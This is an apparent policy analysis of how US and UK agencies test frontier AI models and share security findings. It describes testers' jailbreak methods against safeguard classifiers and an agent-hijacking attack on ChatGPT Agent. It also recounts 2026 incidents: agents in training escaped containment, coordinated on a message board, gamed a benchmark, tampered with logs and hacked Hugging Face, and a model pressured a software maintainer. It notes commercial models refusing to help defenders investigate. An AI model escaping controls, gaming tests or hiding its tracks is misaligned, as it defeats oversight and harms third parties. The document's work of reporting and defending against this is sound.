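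Daniel's experience during the year of lapses and extensions is consistent with this. He has not seen "too much change" in how much companies share, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Established members have contracts, habits and colleagues they trust, so they can keep sharing for a few months without the law's protection. AI companies and their customers are more often newcomers. Daniel also says CISA sends out fewer alerts than it used to, which he blames on lower government staffing and funding.

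The oil and gas industry's withdrawal is the clearest case of companies stopping for legal reasons. It followed the end of CIPAC. CIPAC's charter gave no immunity from lawsuits, so the withdrawal fits Lawfare's account of companies acting on perceived risk before 2015. Experts consulted for a Government Accountability Office report published in autumn 2026 want a long-term renewal of the Act, according to Bureaucracy Times. They are probably right, because a longer renewal has few drawbacks and would spare companies' lawyers a fresh review every few months. But CISA also has to send useful information back, and nothing in the inspector general's figures suggests that a renewal would make it do so.

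## Government testing of AI models in the United States and Britain

CAISI and UK AISI, the American and British bodies that test AI models, get access to the models and look for weaknesses themselves, whereas CISA has to wait until a company decides to report an attack. The best public evidence of what this testing achieves comes from their work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, which both companies described on 12 September that year in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

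### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent operates a computer on a user's behalf. It can act on websites where the user has logged in, so whoever takes control of it gains much of that user's access. OpenAI let CAISI's experts see the product early to learn how it worked, and the experts later attacked the released version.

Government testers found two flaws in an OpenAI agent of the kind found in ordinary software. They at first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from using the flaws, but they got past those protections by adding an agent hijacking attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites.

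A 50% success rate is enough for a criminal with many targets. If the attempts were independent, someone who tried the attack on four users would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report. It had two advantages that developers often lack. It runs the product on its own servers, and the attack needed several weaknesses at once, so removing any one of them would stop it. OpenAI could therefore block the attack without making the model immune to planted instructions, which is much harder. The company didn't say which weakness it repaired.

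### Weak points in the companies' safeguards

From May 2025, UK AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models for biological attacks. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policies and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse. OpenAI turned off individual safeguards for the testers, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts.

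The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some on universal jailbreaks and others on configuration errors that let harmful material through without alerting the monitors. OpenAI changed the product, enforced some policies differently and retrained some filters. It did not publish severity ratings or repair times for these reports.

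By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many alarms that OpenAI would probably ban an attacker before the attack was ready. But an attacker with hundreds of accounts could spread the alarms among them. This is a realistic worry, because the Chinese companies accused of distillation allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk.

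Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen conversations for jailbreaks. The testers received models with full safeguards, partial safeguards and none. They also got the filters' live scores and documents on known weaknesses. The scores help testers see whether they are making progress before they get past a filter. For example, if a filter blocks anything scoring above 50, a tester who rewords a request and sees its score fall from 90 to 60 knows that the rewording is helping, even though the filter still blocks the request.

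The testers got past early filters by planting false statements in the text, disguising wording, and splitting forbidden material into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to counter that whole class of attack. The testers also built a system that automatically turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published its post.

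| What the institutes tested | Testers | Weaknesses reported | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | CAISI | Two flaws, combined into one attack | One business day |
| OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | UK AISI | More than a dozen reports | Not published |
| Anthropic's jailbreak filters | CAISI and UK AISI | Several kinds, no total given | Not published |

The institutes endorsed these accounts but added no figures. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) says CAISI's research led to concrete improvements. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The figures therefore come from the companies, which benefit from looking responsive, though the institutes could have objected if the posts were wrong.

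The arrangement worked much better for the testers than email did for Barton-Cooper, who got only an automated reply from xAI. Government testers could talk to engineers every week, and the companies had agreed in advance to listen. But neither company mentions a warning prompted by a flaw found in the other's model. CAISI and UK AISI worked with both companies and were well placed to check whether an attack on one company's model also worked on the other's, but nobody has described such a check.

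In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they had examined, although those safeguards were improving. Two months later, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Safeguard testing has to continue after a model's release because new attacks keep appearing.

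### The agreements and the taskforce

The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. That August the US institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to new models before and after their release, as described in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST said the institute would work closely with its British partner when suggesting safety improvements to the companies. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

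On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement doesn't list the changed terms. The agreements' stated purposes include improving the companies' products and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition in AI. Companies often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

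By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Very few of these evaluations have led to public reports, partly because a company will hesitate to hand over an unfinished model if the testers might publish its weaknesses.

CAISI also leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, through which other agencies contribute expertise that CAISI's own staff lack. The taskforce began in November 2024 with the NSA and other parts of the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. NIST reports that more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The subjects they cover include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and critical infrastructure.

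If a model gives a detailed answer about handling nuclear material, a computer scientist at CAISI may not be able to tell whether the answer is dangerous or simply wrong, but a specialist at an Energy Department laboratory can. The specialist may be unable to explain the judgement to company engineers who have no security clearance, which is one reason for agreements that permit classified work. NIST says evaluators from across the government regularly give feedback through the taskforce, but it does not describe any flaw that the taskforce found or got fixed.

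The British government has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with UK AISI, and a research partnership with Google DeepMind began in late 2025. UK AISI and CAISI announced collaborations with Microsoft on the same day. UK AISI tests models both before and after release, and government experts, including those at the National Cyber Security Centre, help deal with security risks, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

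### How the two countries work together

Neither government has published a rule for dividing the work. In 2025, American testers attacked the computer security of OpenAI's agent, while British testers attacked the company's biological safeguards. At Anthropic, both tested the same filters. Overlap has some value because a second team may find an attack that the first missed.

The American and British governments jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy, by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, giving defenders a warning four days before the planned deadline for publishing the weights.

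One part of the test used Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known flaw and tries to build a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable downloadable model for cyberattacks in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

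In the other part, the model attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. On average it reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so in six and seven.

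The testers called the results preliminary. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the single success shows only that Kimi K3 can sometimes break into a small, weakly protected network once it has a foothold. The American models had their safeguards switched off, so their scores measure what they can do without the protections on the public versions. Even so, an allied government could use the report to decide how urgently to strengthen its networks. The report is a good example of sharing because it gives the tasks, scores and main limits without including a working attack.

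CAISI has other duties that could strain the partnership. NIST says they include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and keeping the United States dominant in setting international standards. Britain is a testing partner, but its government might one day regulate American models. Nothing in the published work suggests that these duties have limited what CAISI tells the British, though the British might reasonably wonder whether they have.

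### The wider network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change that UK AISI presented as a commitment to rigorous evidence.

In July 2025 UK AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, and was meant to improve testing methods. The network's later publications have also been about methods, and include a list of key practices that members agree on and questions that remain open. Members continued this work at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026.

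Common methods matter because small choices can change a result. UK AISI found that giving an agent more computing power changes its measured ability. It also found cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Two countries' institutes may disagree about the same model, without either having made a mistake, if one allows the agent twice as much computing power or counts successes achieved by cheating. But agreeing on methods doesn't by itself fix a flaw. UK AISI's summaries of the network's work include no case in which one member warned the others about a weakness in a particular model.

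Some members also work in pairs. UK AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 to share research findings and good practice, and Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety and security the following month. Members could warn each other faster through these arrangements than through a large network, though the announcements are about research.

### What section 3 of the executive order provides

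Until June 2026, CAISI led the US government's dealings with companies over testing. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 moved an important decision to the NSA. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The other was a voluntary framework for companies that develop such models. (Section 2(d) of the same order created the clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle.)

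The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. NIST, the parent of CAISI, is only consulted on the system's design, although CAISI has done 40 evaluations. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the result.

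Suppose a company finishes a powerful model on 1 March. It can ask the government whether the model is covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules to protect the company's secrets and limit how officials use the model. From 31 March, the company gives access to trusted partners it has chosen together with the government. These might include a bank or a power company, which could then find and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals get the same tool. The 30-day limit applies only to how long the government has access before these partners do. The public release comes later, and the order sets no limit on how much later.

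*Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days. Just Security reports that President Trump withdrew a draft in May, hours before a signing ceremony, because of worries that it could slow American companies competing with China. Under the final text, section 3 cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing or government approval of new models. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) defends the order on this ground and describes the purpose of access as an "early look" at possible security risks.

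### The framework since August 2026

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't reveal its contents (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Officials presented it the next day to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*), while companies that weren't invited had to rely on leaks.

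Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework applies only to closed models, which companies keep on their own servers rather than release for download. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but the framework does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30 days, several agencies review the model, and the government keeps it in a high-security environment, restricts which employees can access it and logs their access. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, which makes the results more relevant to the version users will get but leaves less time for major fixes.

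The framework leaves out downloadable models, which is a large gap because a developer can't recall copies after publishing the weights. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for closed ones. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* on 5 August that officials had told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models. The Kimi K3 test shows that the institutes can do some of this testing without the framework, at least when a developer offers a model online before publishing its weights.

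The NSA wants more access than the framework provides. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, its deputy director, said at a conference on 27 August. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* notes that access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on government computers or testing it for security. Kosiba named no companies and didn't say whether any had given the NSA an unreleased model. He also didn't make clear whether the review programme was fully running.

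The same article cites reporting by The New York Times that the NSA was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos. The agency used it to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A company that submits a model for a safety review may not want the reviewer to use it for espionage. The order allows for limits on use, but because the framework is secret, outsiders can't tell how strict the limits are or who enforces them.

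In June, officials told CAISI to pause public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers and help businesses avoid unsafe products, and he wanted CAISI to keep working alongside the NSA.

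Reports resumed, but the model assessments NIST has listed since June are all of Chinese models. The public now learns more about American models from Britain than from NIST. In September, for example, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than the company's earlier models did.

The White House still hadn't published the framework by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). It had announced an accord with the industry two weeks earlier, when the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

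### Whether secret tests reassure anyone

A hospital choosing an AI model can currently learn little from the fact that the government has tested it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that customers won't know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how one model compared with another. The threshold also measures how dangerous a model could be if a hacker used it, so a model could fall below the threshold and still leak patients' records.

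Developers have a related complaint about the "covered" label. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, points out that companies can't refuse the label, even though they can refuse to hand over a model, and that the label depends on "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order attaches no direct penalty to the label, but a company can't plan for a threshold it doesn't know, and the large companies that attended the briefing have an advantage over those that didn't. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wants the White House to publish the framework.

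There are good reasons to keep the test questions and detailed results secret. A developer could train a model to do well or badly on the questions, and the results might help a criminal choose the best model for an attack. These reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the number of models reviewed or the procedure for challenging a decision. The Kimi K3 report gave scores for both Chinese and American models without revealing how to attack anything, so the NSA could probably publish something similar after a model's release.

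The ChatGPT Agent case shows that private testing can get a serious flaw fixed quickly, and OpenAI later described the attack and said how long the fix took. No comparable account of a review under the order's new framework has appeared, so the public has to trust that the reviews happen and that someone acts on the results. The order's defenders can reply that the review was never meant to reassure customers. It could plausibly make people safer without their knowing about it, if the government gets an early look and warns the right power companies in time.

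Just Security's article criticises the order as too weak. It describes a government benchmark as a sound foundation but argues that voluntary participation undermines it, because a company with an especially dangerous model can decline to take part. The largest developers have so far had reasons to cooperate, such as government contracts and the wish to avoid worse rules. Those reasons may matter less to a new company with one strong model and little money.

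### Whether voluntary review stays voluntary

Other critics think the review is already compulsory in practice. Adam Conner bases much of his argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) on the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

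Two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, forcing the company to take them offline. Conner argues that every developer now understands what could happen if it refuses a request. Five Democratic senators raised similar concerns in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). They asked the administration how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release, and how a company can appeal. They also warned that unpredictable restrictions could push customers in the United States and abroad towards Chinese models.

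The main reply, made in another Just Security article, is that the president couldn't have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt to run one. The order's ban on licensing supports this view, but the ban covers only section 3 and doesn't limit the government's other powers, including export controls. Courts also act only when someone sues, and a company facing a delay of less than two weeks has little reason to sue a government that can make its next release harder.

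Conner is therefore right that a request can work much like an order, but "licensing" is too strong a term when the evidence is one limited release and one use of export controls. The GPT-5.6 case also came before the framework was ready, so it shows how the administration behaved without written rules. A published framework with firm deadlines might make such requests rarer.

People on different sides have proposed ways to keep testing without this pressure. The James Madison Institute prefers voluntary tests through CAISI a few weeks before release, which need no new legal power, and fears that any compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. The five senators also want a public framework in law. In *Advancing AI safety through state and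 federal action*, OpenAI favours federal leadership of testing and a stronger CAISI.

A law seems the better remedy, because an agreement with CAISI does not protect a company when another department makes the request. A law could set a time limit for each review, require written reasons for a delay and let companies appeal. It could also require the government to publish a short summary after release, which would partly address the complaint about secrecy.

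Allied governments also need clearer rules. The order doesn't mention these governments, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. Conner asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. If it does, UK AISI could lose the early access that let it find more than a dozen weaknesses at OpenAI. Companies may also have doubts about such access after UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents being tested in July 2026 had acted against real people and organisations. But UK AISI has made American products safer by finding flaws in them, and the US government could protect that work by stating publicly that companies may continue to give the institute unreleased models.

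## Joint guidance by allied security agencies, from 2023 to the incidents of 2026

Security agencies from several allied countries sign and publish joint guidance on AI security, although America's allies may never learn what the NSA finds when it reviews an American model. This guidance is the most visible part of their cooperation, but it contains little information about the threats behind the advice.

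### Six documents in two and a half years

| Date | Subject | Led by | Other signatories | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Developing AI systems | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, with CISA | The NSA, the FBI and agencies from 16 other countries | Plan for incidents before releasing a model |
| January 2024 | Using AI systems | Australia's cyber security centre | The other Five Eyes countries, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and Sweden | Keep backups of the model and its training data |
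| April 2024 | Running AI that someone else built | The NSA's AI Security Center | CISA, the FBI and the other Five Eyes countries | Get a threat model from the developer |
| May 2025 | Training data | The NSA's AI Security Center | CISA, the FBI and partners including Britain, Australia and New Zealand | Sign data digitally, so that tampering shows |
| December 2025 | AI that helps to control machinery | CISA and Australia's centre | The NSA and others | Make sure the plant can run if the AI fails |
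| May 2026 | AI agents | CISA, listed first | The NSA and the other Five Eyes countries | Assume that agents may behave unexpectedly |

The April 2024 guidance was the first led by the NSA's centre, and NSA (2024) describes it as building on the two earlier texts. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the Five Eyes agencies that signed it. A bank that buys a chatbot could learn from its threat model, an account of who might attack the system and how, that the maker expects attackers to hide instructions in web pages. The bank could then stop the chatbot from reading pages while it has a customer's account open. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* reports another recommendation, that organisations should repeat their full evaluation whenever they install a new version of a model, because the new version may behave differently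 in ways its maker didn't notice.

The NSA's centre also led the guidance on training data, according to HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices*. Digital Watch's *NSA and allies set AI data security standards* lists ten recommendations from it. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) addresses them to defence companies, federal agencies and infrastructure operators, among others. Digital signatures are useful against someone who alters a dataset after its owner has approved it. They would not have protected the fictional firewall of 2027, because the hackers' traffic really did arrive over the network and a signature would have confirmed that.

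In December 2025, the NSA joined CISA, Australian agencies and others in issuing guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines (NSA lists it among its AI releases). CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents on 1 May 2026. The 30-page document was the Five Eyes' first guidance on the subject, according to Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026). Its main advice, as quoted by TinyFish, is to plan for surprises by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". For example, an office might let an agent archive old files but not delete them.

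### How agencies agree on a text

Little is public about how the agencies write these documents. One agency leads and the others join as partners. Companies can also contribute, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did in 2023. The lead agency presumably circulates a draft, and each partner then needs approval from its own lawyers and senior officials. The spelling in the guidance on agents ("organisations", "prioritising") suggests someone outside the United States wrote at least part of it.

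Every signatory has to accept every sentence, so the most cautious agency probably decides how much secret knowledge the guidance includes. When the NSA released the April 2024 text, Dave Luber, then its cybersecurity director, cited "advanced threat analysis" as one of the agency's strengths. But the advice, such as keeping logs, restricting access and hiring outsiders to test the system, would be familiar to any good security engineer.

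Intelligence can still influence which dangers the agencies mention. The April 2024 text advises organisations to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs and to guard the model's weights. Academics had published ways of stealing a model through queries years earlier, so the agencies could have given this advice without secret information. The NSA may also have already had signs of the distillation campaigns that American agencies later blamed on Chinese companies, but readers cannot tell whether such intelligence prompted the advice.

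Signing commits a state to very little, because the guidance is voluntary and the signatories are agencies rather than governments. It doesn't oblige a country to pass a law or to warn the other signatories when it finds a flaw. The guidance may affect companies more. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises the law firm's clients to prepare for rising compliance expectations and to build "defensible records of risk mitigation". After a breach, a customer's lawyer could ask why the company ignored advice from six security agencies.

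### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 May 2026, a week after the agencies advised organisations to expect unexpected behaviour from agents, an OpenAI agent in training tried to break into an internal server. It had been given a spreadsheet task that depended on files on the internet, which it couldn't reach, and the server, which supplied software packages, was one of the few systems available to it. The attempt failed. Over the next few days, other agents started using the same server as a message board, leaving notes for one another. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the server to get onto the internet, and around that time one of OpenAI's internal teams noticed.

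OpenAI describes these events in its technical report, along with two later chances to stop. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit security flaws, and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the package server down. Staff then discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. They took the server offline, repaired it and reported the flaw to the server's maker, JFrog. They restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

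The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its infrastructure, using logins that people had accidentally exposed online and flaws in the site's own systems. They gained administrator control of one group of servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

OpenAI's analysis offers a plausible explanation for the agents' persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had also disabled the safeguards against hacking to measure everything the models could do.

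### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company told users to replace their access tokens and said it had informed law enforcement. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was.

The company also had trouble investigating. Its staff wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the commercial models they tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. The attacking agents were running without such safeguards. The refusals slowed the investigation, and the staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could download and run themselves.

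OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and announced its models' role on 21 July, a week after the break-in ended. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that uses AI to examine agents' written reasoning. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in began.

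In updates to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. It also told JFrog about the second flaw. In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention any report to CISA, the NSA or any foreign government. If both companies had used CISA's playbook, a CISA analyst might have matched Hugging Face's intruder with the strange traffic that OpenAI had seen since June, but OpenAI would have had to report a problem it still thought was internal.

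### Who investigated

OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a large security firm, to check its findings about the networks. Hugging Face published its own 23-page account of the attack in late July (Fortune, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI, examined what the agents had been trying to do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used a shared message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. According to METR's report, about 700 agents joined the attack.

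Three people did this work over six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the opening of the report as reposted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI could redact the text, but the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They focused mostly on the week OpenAI defined as the incident, so their work is good evidence of what the agents did that week but weaker evidence of why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue in June.

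According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log all such incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations.

The other well-documented case that July happened at a government laboratory. UK AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI says no harm resulted. It led the investigation into its own test and published the findings in October. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

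Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Google and Meta also acknowledged that their models had left test environments and hacked real organisations that summer. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes are possible. The lack of a reliable count is a good argument for METR's logs.

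### The practices of October 2026

American agencies published advice on this kind of incident on 16 October, and the NSA announced it four days later. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists its authors as CAISI and the NSA's centre, both under their new "super intelligence" names, and CISA. No allied agency is listed, although a British institute had just had an incident of this kind. The document is public, so allies can still use it.

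The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that break the limits its operator has set. Instructions count even if they come from an attacker, so the definition would exclude the case of the electricity company's assistant, which obeyed hidden text in an email. The Hugging Face break-in fits the definition because nobody had told the agents to leave their test environment. It was also a cybersecurity incident, with Hugging Face as the target. An agent that made unauthorised payments could cause a control incident without hacking anything.

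A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but didn't. The failed attempt of 8 May was at least a near-miss. Under the agencies' definition, an incident need not affect anyone outside the organisation, so the message board probably qualified as one even before the agents reached the internet. The announcement by NSA (2026) is narrower and refers to actions "with real-world impacts", so a company that relied on it alone might leave the message board out of its records.

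The ten practices cover five stages, and OpenAI's experience shows what each stage is for.

| Stage | Practices | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Trained staff and clear procedures | Many agents shared one package server and one login |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Test and secure the monitors | A tool raised an alert on 27 June |
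| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence; 6. Shut down unwanted activity | Staff let the test continue |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before resuming | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again on 8 July |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Inform the public | Hugging Face heard on 20 July, the public on 21 July |

The advice on preparation is more specific than most joint guidance. Laboratories should discard infrastructure after one use where they can, so that one agent can't leave notes for the next. They should let agents connect only to addresses on a strict list. They should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so they shouldn't treat a package server as safe just because nobody has found a flaw in it yet. Staff should rehearse for incidents and open a channel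 through which outsiders can report them, including victims who suspect a particular laboratory.

Johnson points to two recommendations that could be expensive. One is that senior executives should be told the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The other is that laboratories should not rely only on AI to watch their agents. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that relying almost entirely on AI for this monitoring had become normal practice, because the agents produce more data than people can read. OpenAI's new procedure is a reasonable compromise. AI monitors flag suspicious behaviour, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

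The advice covers reporting to the people affected, the government and the public. It is voluntary, so a company breaks no rule by ignoring it. The agencies acknowledge that some practices may apply only to more serious incidents, but they leave severity scores to future work. Until there is a common scale, each laboratory has to decide for itself whether an incident is serious, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it isn't.

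### Whether the July incidents prompted the advice

The agencies did not present the October document as a response to Hugging Face, although the table may suggest that it was one. The NSA's announcement mentions only the growing use of the technology, and the document's introduction refers to incidents that "might occur". When the agencies write that "these incidents" raise new problems, they mean the ones that might occur. Johnson quotes the phrase after describing the summer's escapes, which gives the impression that the agencies meant those.

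Work on the subject also began before July. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting on 14 May with more than 400 participants from government, companies and universities, which NIST held because of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The participants discussed attacks on AI systems and harm from AI's unintended actions, and the report calls for resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. The NSA's centre had already listed incident response in April 2024 among the topics on which it planned to write guidance with partners abroad.

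The agencies would probably have published similar guidance anyway. The July events very likely influenced the passages about agents communicating through unintended channels, since the details fit so well, but that is an inference from the text.

### Who follows the advice

There is very little evidence that organisations change what they do because of joint guidance. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* matches the October practices to monitoring products the company sells. This shows that a vendor expects customers to care about the guidance, but not that any customer has adopted it. OpenAI has made many of the changes the agencies recommend, including stricter network limits, stronger isolation and faster ways to stop a test, but it announced them before the guidance appeared and gave the break-in as the reason. Uptake would be easier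 to judge if companies published which of the ten practices they follow and let an outside auditor check.

Critics call joint guidance general and slow, and the dates support the charge of slowness. Advice on incident response came two and a half years after the NSA's centre announced its plan, and three months after the incident in which it would have been most useful. In a joint statement of 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". Getting approval from several governments presumably adds to the delay. If the American agencies left their allies out to save time, they also gave up the chance to include what UK AISI had learned from its own test.

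Critics are right that the earlier documents are general, but generality has advantages. Advice to keep logs and restrict access will still be sound when today's models are obsolete, and it applies to hospitals as well as banks. The Five Eyes were right in May to tell organisations to expect surprises from agents, but they were writing for organisations that adopt agents. A laboratory needed more specific advice, such as not to let hundreds of agents share a server, and the October text provides advice of that kind.

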